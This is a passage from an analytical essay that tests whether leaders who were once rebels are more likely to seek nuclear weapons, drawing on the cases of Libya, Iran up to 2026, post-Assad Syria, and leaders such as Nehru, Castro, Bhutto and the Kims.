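The most plausible account combines these explanations. Economic decline and isolation made Qaddafi willing to trade the programme. The invasion of Iraq and the discovery of the shipment made it riskier to keep, and the promises from Bush and Blair made giving it up seem less dangerous.

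### One leader, two opposite decisions

A leader's past does not change, so it cannot explain why the leader changes course. Qaddafi's coup may help to explain why he was more interested in a bomb than the king he overthrew, but something else must have changed before he gave the programme up. This does not contradict Fuhrmann and Horowitz's finding, which concerns the average difference between former rebels and other leaders.

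Giving up the bomb was also a gamble. Qaddafi suspected the talks were a trap and went ahead without the security guarantee Libya had asked for. If buying centrifuges in secret and surrendering them to old enemies both show a willingness to take risks, that trait does little to predict which one a leader will choose.

Learning offers a more flexible explanation, because new experiences can change what a leader believes about force. The 1969 coup had been quick and easy, but the defeat in Chad, the American air strikes and a decade of sanctions gave Qaddafi reasons to doubt that confrontation would keep working. He became more cautious in the 1990s. Libyan support for terrorism declined, and he withdrew from the Aouzou Strip in 1994 after the International Court of Justice awarded it to Chad. But he also expanded the nuclear programme during those years, so he may have come to doubt the value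 of fighting while still wanting the bomb.

The weak constraints on Qaddafi's rule also made the nuclear programme easy to stop as well as to start. *Iran Is Drawing the Wrong Lesson from Libya’s Experience* (Manara Magazine, 2026), by a former American ambassador who took part in the final talks in Tripoli, describes a split on the Libyan side. Musa Kusa, the intelligence chief, wanted a deal, while Abdullah Senussi, the head of military intelligence and Qaddafi's brother-in-law, opposed handing over anything. They argued in front of the foreign negotiators. Once Kusa had persuaded Qaddafi, no institution could block the decision.

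### The overthrow of 2011

Many Libyan officials regretted the agreement well before 2011. They told Braut-Hegghammer that they felt cheated and humiliated because the economic benefits were disappointing and other governments still treated Libya as a second-class state. Saif al-Islam said one of his father's main worries had been that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising against him.

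Libyans rose against Qaddafi in February 2011, and he used the army against them. In March the United States, Britain and their allies began bombing his forces under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. Rebels captured and killed him in October. Britain had promised in a joint letter in 2006 not to use force against Libya. The United States had never given a formal guarantee, and memoirs of Barack Obama's White House suggest that the 2003 agreement barely came up when officials debated whether to intervene. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members warned that countries like Iran might conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

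Within days, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic", according to PRI (2011). After a later nuclear test, North Korea's state news agency spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programmes halfway (Transcend Media Service, *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Khamenei* reported that Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, compared the incentives Libya had accepted to candy given to a child and said Iran had been right not to retreat.

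The former ambassador argues in Manara Magazine that they misread the case. Repression, corruption and economic mismanagement brought Qaddafi down, and no weapon would have fixed those problems. This argument explains the uprising better than the bombing. Braut-Hegghammer thinks other states would have been much more reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed Libya in 2011.

Libya had no nuclear weapon to give up in 2003, and nothing in its record suggests that it would have had one by 2011 if it had continued its program. The stronger lesson is that keeping his side of the nuclear agreement did not protect Qaddafi when Western governments found another reason to turn on him.

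It is harder to show that Libya's fate changed anyone's policy. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that North Korea had already rejected the Libyan example and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Khamenei was defending a position Iran already held. For both governments, Qaddafi's death was at least a convenient argument for continuing what they were doing.

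## Iran: a revolutionary state that stopped and restarted its nuclear programme

Iran's government has changed course on nuclear technology more often than Qaddafi did. Since the 1979 revolution it has neglected the programme it inherited, revived it, stopped the part devoted to weapons, accepted strict limits on the rest and then enriched uranium to higher levels than ever before. Until March 2026 only two men had held the country's highest office, Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei, and both had worked to overthrow the shah, so a rebel past cannot explain the timing of these changes, just as it cannot in Qaddafi's case.

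### The shah's programme and the revolution

The last shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, began Iran's nuclear programme with American help. A research reactor supplied by the United States started up in Tehran in 1967, and Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. In 1974, when high oil prices had made the government rich, the shah announced plans for about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, or some twenty large reactors. In 1975, a German company, Kraftwerk Union, began building the first two at Bushehr on the Gulf coast.

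It is unclear whether the shah wanted a bomb. In 1974 he told a French journalist that Iran would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought, and his government quickly denied it. Akbar Etemad, who ran the programme, later said the shah saw no need for nuclear weapons while Iran had the strongest army in the region, but wanted to keep the option open. If Jo and Gartzke's start date of 1974 is right, a hereditary monarch began Iran's pursuit of the bomb.

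Khomeini's government at first had little interest in the nuclear programme it inherited. Many of the new officials thought the reactors were a waste of money that would leave Iran dependent on the West. Iran stopped paying Kraftwerk Union, which withdrew in 1979 with one reactor mostly built. Khomeini reportedly suggested storing wheat in the unfinished reactor. Many nuclear scientists emigrated.

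Iran's new rulers chose to let the nuclear programme lapse, and the United States also stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran reactor. Iranian officials now emphasise the loss of foreign support. *Iran Advances Its Nuclear Programme* (Perera, 2026) quotes Mohammad Reza Kardan, the head of Iran's nuclear regulator, as saying that all contracts were cancelled after the revolution and that "we had to depend on ourselves".

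Between 1979 and 1981 Iran held American diplomats hostage for 444 days and called on Muslims elsewhere to overthrow their governments, yet its nuclear programme nearly disappeared. This is surprising if revolutionaries seek nuclear weapons because they are bold.

### The war with Iraq

Iraq started the war by invading Iran on 22 September 1980, after months of border clashes and appeals from Khomeini for Iraqis to rise against Saddam Hussein. Saddam feared that the revolution would spread to Iraq's Shia majority, and he also saw an opportunity because purges had weakened the Iranian army. For Iran, the invasion is a good example of other states' hostility drawing a new revolutionary government into a war. But Saddam was himself a former rebel, so the attack also fits the claim that former rebels take greater risks as leaders.

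By the end of May 1982 Iranian forces had recaptured the port of Khorramshahr, and Saddam soon offered to withdraw. Khomeini refused to settle while Saddam remained in power, and Iranian troops crossed into Iraq in July. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of parliament, later recalled that Khomeini had doubts about entering Iraq and that military commanders changed his mind. If so, their advice partly explains the decision. But Rafsanjani had helped run the war and had his own reputation to protect. Khomeini could also have stopped the fighting at any time in the next six years.

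Khomeini finally agreed to end the war with Iraq in July 1988 by accepting a United Nations ceasefire resolution, a decision he compared to drinking poison. Several hundred thousand people had died in the war. Iran was losing ground, and its navy had been fighting the American navy in the Gulf. Khomeini explained the decision to senior officials in a letter that Rafsanjani published in 2006. In it, he listed what Mohsen Rezaei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, had said he would need to go back on the offensive: five years, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of aircraft, and laser and atomic weapons. Khomeini treated the list as a reason to end the war. He had been willing to accept enormous losses, but he responded to evidence that he could not win.

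### Restarting the programme

Iran had resumed nuclear work well before the ceasefire. It later told the IAEA that it had begun centrifuge research in 1985, and in 1987 it bought drawings from the Khan network, which later supplied Libya.

One account says Khomeini wanted a weapon from the start. In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, described an internal IAEA document about an April 1984 meeting. According to the document, Khamenei, then president, told senior officials that Khomeini had decided to revive the nuclear programme because this was the only way to protect the revolution from the United States and Israel. The IAEA has never endorsed this account in a published report.

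In a 2015 interview, Rafsanjani gave a more modest account, saying that Iran had wanted the possibility of a bomb in case its enemy used one, but that the idea had never become real. Iran had good reason to worry, because Iraq had its own nuclear programme and was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops, which the UN Security Council did little to stop. Iraqi aircraft also bombed the unfinished reactors at Bushehr.

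The same leader therefore let one nuclear programme decay and approved another within about six years, during which Iran's position became far more dangerous. The war also explains Iran's distrust of foreign help better than rebellion does. Kardan likewise traces Iran's self-reliance to what other countries did after the revolution.

### The weapons project and the halt in 2003

When Khomeini died in June 1989, Khamenei succeeded him as Supreme Leader, and Rafsanjani became president two months later. Iran imported uranium from China in 1991 and hired Russia in 1995 to finish a reactor at Bushehr. Around 2000 the defence ministry brought its weapons research together in one organisation, the Amad Plan, under the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 describe a plan for five warheads.

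In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The following March the United States invaded Iraq, leaving it with armies on two of Iran's borders. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. It halted the weapons project at about the same time.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work because of international pressure. In 2015 the IAEA also found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. It said the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills, and it found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran still denies ever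 having had a weapons programme.

Qaddafi gave up his programme two months after Iran's agreement with the Europeans. Exposure and the invasion of Iraq were among the pressures on both countries, but Iran had much more to keep. It had its own trained scientists and a partly built enrichment plant, and it could stop designing warheads without giving up the technology for making their fuel.

### Khamenei's religious ruling

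Also around 2003, Khamenei began to say that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. In August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that he had issued a fatwa, a ruling by a qualified religious scholar, against producing, stockpiling or using them. Some of his other statements condemned only their use. Isfahani (2026) argues in the opinion article *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* that the real ban only ever covered use, and that it was false to describe it as a prohibition on the bomb.

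Whatever its exact scope, the ruling did not prevent the Amad Plan, which ran while Khamenei was Supreme Leader. He may have changed his mind, thought research was permissible, or used religion to justify a retreat he was making for other reasons.

Iran's record on chemical weapons is a further reason for doubt. Iranian officials often say that Khomeini considered them forbidden, but in 1998 Iran acknowledged that late in the war with Iraq it had developed the ability to make them, so the government had worked around the objection when the pressure was great enough.

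Still, Khamenei ruled for more than twenty years after 2003, and there is no public evidence that he ever ordered a bomb. According to Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026), many American analysts thought his religious reluctance was genuine. But restraint also helped Iran avoid war and sanctions, so his behaviour alone cannot show how much the religious ruling mattered to him.

### From 3.67 to 60 percent

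The later disputes are mostly about how far Iran may enrich uranium. Power reactors usually run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Almost all the work of reaching 90 percent, rather than two-thirds of it, is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent.

Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which about 7 are uranium-235. Enrichment gets rid of the others, nearly all of which are uranium-238:

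| Level of enrichment | Other atoms left beside the 7 | Removed since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 993 | – |
| 3.67% | 184 | 809 |
| 20% | 28 | 156 |
| 60% | 5 | 23 |
| 90% | 1 | 4 |

Real plants also lose some of the uranium-235, but a full calculation gives much the same answer. By the time uranium is enriched to 60 percent, the centrifuges have done about 98 or 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that 60 percent material could be used directly in a bomb, although the bomb would be large and unwieldy.

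Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, after its talks with the Europeans failed. That year the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which demanded a halt and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. By 2010 Iran was enriching some uranium to 20 percent.

Khamenei allowed secret talks with the United States in Oman even before the more conciliatory Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013. In the deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to close inspection and, for fifteen years, to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The aim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations overview *What Are Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*, was to keep Iran at least a year away from a weapon.

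President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. After assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, against the wishes of Rouhani's government. Iran started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

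Iran announced most of these steps in advance and told the IAEA about them, which made them useful for bargaining. Regional analysts think Khamenei also hoped that keeping his intentions unclear would deter an attack without the danger of building a bomb, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*, which summarises a New York Times report of November 2026.

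This makes Iran hard to classify after 2003. Enriching uranium to 60 percent has little civilian justification, but it is not the same as making a weapon. CFR reports that in February 2025 American intelligence believed a secret team of Iranian scientists was looking for a faster, cruder way to build a nuclear weapon. A researcher could reasonably record the years from 2004 to 2025 as pursuit, exploration or mere technical capacity.

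### Who counts as Iran's leader?

Iran has an elected president, but the Supreme Leader commands the armed forces. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) notes that the Supreme Leader would also have the final say on whether Iran leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table shows who held the two offices when Iran's nuclear policy changed.

| Date | Decision | Supreme Leader | President |
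|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Abandons most of the shah's programme | Khomeini | None yet |
| About 1985 | Begins centrifuge research | Khomeini | Ali Khamenei |
| About 2000 | Organises a weapons project | Ali Khamenei | Mohammad Khatami |
| 2003 | Halts the project and suspends enrichment | Ali Khamenei | Mohammad Khatami |
| 2006 | Resumes enrichment | Ali Khamenei | Mahmoud Ahmadinejad |
| 2015 | Accepts limits | Ali Khamenei | Hassan Rouhani |
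| 2019–21 | Breaks the limits and reaches 60 percent | Ali Khamenei | Hassan Rouhani |

Changes of leader do not explain why Iran stopped and restarted its nuclear programme. Khamenei was Supreme Leader for every decision from about 2000 onwards. Khatami was president both during the weapons project and when it ended, and Rouhani was president both when the deal was made and when Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent.

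Fuhrmann and Horowitz's manuscript attributes Iran's pursuit of the bomb to Rafsanjani, a former rebel, until 1997 and then to Khatami, whom they do not count as one. The Supreme Leader, Khamenei, is a better choice for a study of nuclear decisions. He was also a former rebel, since the shah's police arrested him several times for his part in Khomeini's movement and eventually sent him into internal exile.

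Replacing the two presidents with Khamenei would probably strengthen the link between a rebel past and pursuit of the bomb only slightly, because it affects just 13 of the sample's 214 leader-years of pursuit. Iran would have 12 leader-years under one former rebel, instead of nine under Rafsanjani and four under Khatami. (The original version counts 1997 twice because both men governed that year.) The list of leaders who pursued the bomb would still include 29 former rebels, but it would have 11 other leaders instead of 12.

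The choice matters more for what we can learn from Iran about that link. If the presidents count, a leader without a rebel past continued the programme and then stopped the weapons work. If the Supreme Leaders count, every Iranian leader from 1979 until 2026 was a former rebel and can be compared only with the shah or earlier governments. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the leaders' past from that of everything else that changed in 1979, including the loss of Iran's alliance with the United States.

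### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces are left over from the weapons programme that ended in 2003. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran, starting a twelve-day war in which the United States bombed the main nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

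The bombing badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but ended most inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament passed that month. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attack began on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms each. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) explains that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. News reports nevertheless often describe the June 2025 estimate as Iran's present stockpile.

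The IAEA also does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium but made it much harder to be sure that Iran was not building a weapon.

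Talks between Iran and the United States resumed in Oman in February 2026, shortly after Iran's government violently suppressed nationwide protests. Khamenei called the talks "nonsense", but his foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said they had made good progress. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. The strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials, and Iran fired missiles at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states.

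A memorandum in June was meant to end this second war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would at least have diluted its enriched uranium, and the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently lifting them. The arrangement collapsed within weeks, and both sides resumed their attacks.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that this was the first such referral in twenty years. The Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 referral, but this time Russia and China voted against the resolution, and either can veto action by the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore considers such action unlikely. The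 earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025.

Iran's foreign ministry replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused any "non-compliance", according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This is a reasonable explanation for why inspectors could not visit the bombed sites, but it does not explain the June 2025 finding, which came a day before the attacks began.

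By November Iran had told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, but the lack of inspections was one of the main reasons for alarm about those sites. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported that American aircraft struck Iran again on about 7 November, while the two governments were negotiating. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

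### A new leader who was nine in 1979

The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the Supreme Leader, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba in March 2026. Mojtaba, born in 1969, was nine when the shah fell. As a teenager he reportedly served in the last years of the war with Iraq, but he took no part in overthrowing a government. He is the first Supreme Leader who would not count as a former rebel under Fuhrmann and Horowitz's definition.

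Yet American intelligence agencies think that he is more willing than his father was to build a nuclear weapon, although his father had a rebel past and he does not. They based this partly on intercepted communications, according to ANI's *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms*, which summarises a New York Times report from July.

The assessment is weaker than it first sounds because the agencies were interpreting material from before the war that began in February and had no new intelligence from after Mojtaba Khamenei took power. People may speak more freely about a bomb when someone else has to decide. But the material's early date also rules out the death of Mojtaba's father as the cause of the attitude the analysts describe.

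Outsiders cannot be sure how much the Supreme Leader decides. Isfahani says that no independently verified photograph or recording of him has appeared since February and that the Revolutionary Guard effectively ran the country at the height of the war. On 31 October the Supreme Leader's website published an order for military commanders to answer any threat "with no geographical limit", but did not say when or where the meeting at which he had supposedly issued it took place. If commanders are making policy in his name, his childhood explains little about that policy.

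Support for a bomb has also spread well beyond the new leader. Sharifi reported in October, in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, that Ali Khamenei's death had weakened the political taboo, though it had not necessarily cancelled his religious ruling. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts called a review of military doctrine and of Iran's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "unavoidable necessity". A country can leave the treaty on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, and then no longer has to accept the treaty's inspections.

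Supporters of a bomb argue that restraint has failed. They say Iran stopped short of a weapon, yet the United States and Israel attacked it twice while it was negotiating or preparing to negotiate. Sina Toossi of the Center for International Policy in Washington told the New York Times that advocates of restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained from it.

The main argument against building a bomb is that trying would invite another attack before the bomb was ready. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former diplomat, made this case in the newspaper *Shargh* and warned that public talk about weapons was already making war harder to prevent. The risk of attack depends largely on whether Iran could finish the work in secret. The killing of Fakhrizadeh and the theft of the Amad documents suggest that Israeli intelligence has often known what Iran was doing. However, Israel believes that Iran has moved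 thousands of centrifuges into a complex under a mountain near Natanz, where airstrikes may not reach them.

The old revolutionaries do not all agree on nuclear policy. Rouhani, who preached against the shah in the 1970s, still supports a peaceful programme, as does President Masoud Pezeshkian. Rezaei, who belonged to an armed underground group before the revolution, was the commander who listed atomic weapons among his needs in 1988. He is now secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which would consider any change in that policy before the Supreme Leader decided. In early November he said that no new decision had been made, but that Iranians were debating whether to keep the same doctrine if war broke out again.

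The timing of Iran's decisions fits external pressure much better than any leader's biography. The government revived the programme during a war, halted the weapons work when it feared an American invasion, accepted limits under sanctions and broke them after the United States left the deal. But pressure has had different effects at different times. In 2003 the threat of attack helped persuade Iran to stop, perhaps because stopping still seemed likely to keep the country safe. After two wars, fewer Iranian officials believe that stopping would protect it.

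The revolution may still matter indirectly. It turned the United States and Israel from Iran's partners into its enemies, and Khomeini and Khamenei kept up the hostility for decades. If that hostility made a nuclear deterrent more attractive, it helps explain the nuclear programme even under a leader who was too young to have taken part in the revolution. But the explanation would then rest more on Iran's conflicts with other states, which any successor inherits, than on the Supreme Leader's personal appetite for risk.

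Araghchi said on 5 December that Iran's nuclear policy had not changed, according to a brief item in Chinese, Eastmoney's *伊朗外交部长阿拉格表示 核政策未发生改变* (2026). The next day Iran's mission in Vienna rejected a proposed 3 percent ceiling on enrichment, saying that no treaty that binds Iran contains such a limit, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). If Mojtaba Khamenei orders a bomb, a future version of the nuclear data would record the decision under a leader with no rebel past, although most of the enriched uranium would come from his father's time in office.

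## Rebels who held back and non-rebels who went ahead

If Mojtaba Khamenei orders a nuclear bomb, he will join several leaders who sought one without having been rebels. Far more former rebels never tried to build one, including some who had strong reasons to. The most recent is Ahmed al-Sharaa, who took power in Syria in December 2024.

Al-Sharaa went to Iraq in 2003 to fight the American occupation and spent about five years in prison there. In 2011 he returned to Syria and founded a branch of al-Qaeda, which he broke with in 2016. His forces attacked from the north-west in November 2024 and reached Damascus in eleven days. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. Al-Sharaa is a former rebel, and he may also meet Colgan's test for a revolutionary leader, since his government has dissolved the ruling Baath Party, dropped its ideology and changed how the country chooses its president.

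### Al-Sharaa's foreign policy

When Assad fell, Israel moved troops into a buffer zone in southern Syria and destroyed much of the country's heavy weaponry from the air. It has kept launching strikes and incursions since, according to Xinhua's *Syria working on security agreement with Israel* (2026). Al-Sharaa has responded mainly with diplomacy. In July 2026 he said he wanted a security agreement that could lead to peace, although Syria would keep its claim to the Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967. "We are avoiding getting into confrontations," he said, according to Reuters' *Syria president tells Al Jazeera his country seeks security deal with Israel* (2026).

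The talks have stalled. On 5 December al-Sharaa said Syria was waiting for Israel to form a new government. Sky News Arabia reported that he made any agreement conditional on Israel leaving the areas it had entered since Assad's fall. A day earlier, Israeli troops had killed six men who tried to attack from Syrian territory, according to The Yeshiva World's *Syria’s Al-Sharaa Urges Israel’s Next Government To Seek An Agreement*.

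The United States once offered $10 million for information leading to al-Sharaa. In May 2025 President Trump met him in Riyadh and announced an end to American sanctions. Syria joined the American-led coalition against Islamic State that November. The two presidents met again at the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026 (photograph in Swan, 2026, *Syrian security pact could pave way for peace deal with Israel*).

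Turkey supported Syrian rebels during the civil war, and in August 2025 it agreed to train and advise the new army. Al-Sharaa has therefore given foreign governments a large role in Syria's security, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that former rebels distrust allies.

### Opening the old government's weapons sites

Assad's government gave up most of its declared chemical weapons by 2014 but kept others hidden. The new authorities worked with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban, to identify what was left. They began destroying it in September 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*). The OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). In November, the Syrian state news agency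 reported that the OPCW's director-general had praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

The nuclear sites date from a secret programme centred on the al-Kibar reactor in eastern Syria, which North Korea built and Israel bombed in 2007. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA to disclose leftover nuclear material. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, visited in August and saw stores of uranium metal and graphite, according to Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) puts the uranium at 73 tonnes. The IAEA also found that Assad's government had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel plant and a storage site, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria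 was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

The IAEA's board voted unanimously to close the Syrian case on 9 September, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past*). The United States said Syria had set an example for other countries (Hammoud, 2026, *US says Syria sets example in meeting nuclear non-proliferation obligations*).

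Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said the government had cooperated out of conviction, without being forced (Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet, *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu*, 2026). But the government was under heavy pressure. Israel bombed the entrances to one storage site soon after Assad fell and later threatened to bomb it again if the material stayed there, according to Ynet's *IAEA to remove nuclear material from secret Syrian site* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Israel also suspected that Syria was trying to get into the site, possibly with Turkish help. The United States then brokered an arrangement to prevent a clash. Syrian officials said they had not known about the material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, Syria, Israel reach deal to remove material from Syrian nuclear site*.

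Letting the inspectors in also did Syria little military harm. Seventy-three tonnes of natural uranium contain a little over 500 kilograms of uranium-235, but Syria has no plant that could enrich it. Uranium can also be used to make plutonium in a reactor, but al-Kibar is in ruins. Syria has not given up the uranium either. Ynet reported that the IAEA would soon remove it, but al-Shaibani said a week later that it would stay in Syrian custody under IAEA safeguards.

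### Temperament or weakness?

A weak leader and a cautious one may treat a stronger enemy similarly. The difference should be easier to see with weaker opponents, and al-Sharaa has been readier to use force against them. In March 2025 Syrian troops exchanged fire with Lebanese forces across the border, which researchers could well record as a militarized dispute. In July 2025 al-Sharaa sent troops into Suwayda, a mainly Druze province in the south. He pulled them out after Israel bombed the defence ministry in Damascus, and later said the alternative was open war with Israel.

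The campaign that brought al-Sharaa to power also suggests that he was more calculating than cautious. He largely kept to a ceasefire in the north-west for more than four years, then attacked when Assad's ally Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened another ally, Hezbollah.

Some evidence suggests a more general restraint. In July 2026 al-Sharaa ruled out sending forces into Lebanon, whose army is weak. But intervening there could have meant fighting Hezbollah in areas that Israel regularly bombs, so this too may have been a practical judgement.

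Syria's weakness therefore seems the better explanation so far. The World Bank has estimated that rebuilding the country will cost $216 billion, and the government needs foreign money and an end to Israeli attacks. Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, whom Ynet cites, says the government wants to settle the chemical and nuclear cases because they could hamper its efforts to restore Syria's international standing. Al-Sharaa's temperament will be easier to judge if Syria recovers and he is freer to take risks.

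Two years is also a short time. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that several former rebels started nuclear programmes soon after taking office, including Pierre Mendès France in the same year and Ernesto Geisel a year later. But by their own dates, Mao waited about seven years, Tito eight and Park Chung-hee nine.

### Nehru and Castro

Jawaharlal Nehru, a nonviolent rebel in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data, governed India for almost 17 years without ordering a bomb. Unlike al-Sharaa, he was acquiring the means to build one. Canada supplied a research reactor that started up in 1960, and Nehru approved a plant to separate plutonium from its fuel. He also had a dangerous neighbour in China, which defeated India in a border war in 1962.

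Kennedy argues that Nehru trusted moral persuasion because it had worked against the British. If he is right, what leaders learn from rebellion depends on the methods that brought them success. Nehru was not a pacifist, however, and in 1961 he sent the army to take Goa from Portugal.

Nehru died in May 1964, and China tested its first bomb that October. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, whom the British had also jailed, approved work on nuclear explosives within weeks of the test. Both men had been rebels, so a rebel past cannot explain why only Shastri went ahead. The Chinese test is a more likely reason, though nobody knows how Nehru would have responded to it.

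Fidel Castro is a harder case for a theory based on risk. He accepted Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, and when an American invasion seemed close, he wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. He also ordered Cuban gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. Khrushchev then agreed, without consulting Castro, to remove the missiles. Castro tried to keep the smaller nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had brought to Cuba, but the Soviet envoy refused.

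Castro clearly wanted nuclear weapons in Cuba, and he had just learned not to rely on his ally. Yet he does not appear on Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of leaders who pursued the bomb. Cuba was poor and had few nuclear specialists, and the United States would probably have attacked if it had discovered a weapons programme. The United States had also indicated, as part of the settlement, that it would not invade. Castro took risks elsewhere, sending large Cuban forces to fight in Angola and Ethiopia in the 1970s.

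### Bhutto, the Kims and Assad

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto came from a landowning family and became a minister in his thirties. In the mid-1960s, as foreign minister, he urged Pakistan's ruler, Ayub Khan, to seek nuclear weapons, but Ayub refused. Ayub had taken power in a coup in 1958, so he would count as a former rebel under Fuhrmann and Horowitz's definition. Bhutto took over in December 1971, days after Pakistan lost a war with India and lost the territory that became Bangladesh. The next month he gathered the country's scientists and asked them to build a bomb.

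Pakistan's former rebel therefore held back, and the leader who was not a rebel went ahead after a disastrous defeat. But Bhutto's coding as a non-rebel is debatable, because he helped lead the protests that forced Ayub from office in 1969 and went to prison for it. If Nehru's campaign counts as rebellion, Bhutto's arguably should too. Recoding him would remove an exception to the theory, but if researchers looked for a rebel past only in cases that don't fit, they would make the theory impossible to refute.

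Kim Jong-il was a small child when his father, Kim Il-sung, returned from guerrilla war and exile to lead North Korea. He inherited the nuclear programme in 1994, agreed that year to freeze the country's plutonium production, and tested a bomb in 2006. His son Kim Jong-un, who took over in 2011, carried out four of North Korea's six nuclear tests and developed missiles that could reach the United States.

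Kim Jong-un cannot count for or against the original finding, because the main analysis leaves out countries that already have the bomb. Both younger Kims inherited much of what might make a ruler want the bomb, including a hostile relationship with the United States and a state that a former guerrilla had built around self-reliance. Like Mojtaba Khamenei, they show how a rebel's influence could continue under his successors. By the time Kim Jong-un took power, giving up the weapons may have looked riskier than keeping them.

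Bashar al-Assad may be another leader without a rebel past who pursued the bomb. He trained as an eye doctor and inherited the presidency in 2000, and American intelligence dated the start of work on the al-Kibar reactor to about 2001. But Syria's nuclear dealings with North Korea may have begun in the late 1990s under his father, Hafez, who had taken power in a coup. A former rebel later opened the al-Kibar site to inspectors.

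### What would count against the claim

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's claim is about averages, so individual exceptions cannot refute it, but some weaken it much more than others. The table uses approximate rates from their data to compare the possibility that former rebels and other leaders pursue the bomb at different rates with the possibility that both groups pursue it at the overall rate of 3.1 percent.

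| What happens in one leader-year | Chance if the groups differ | Chance if they do not | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
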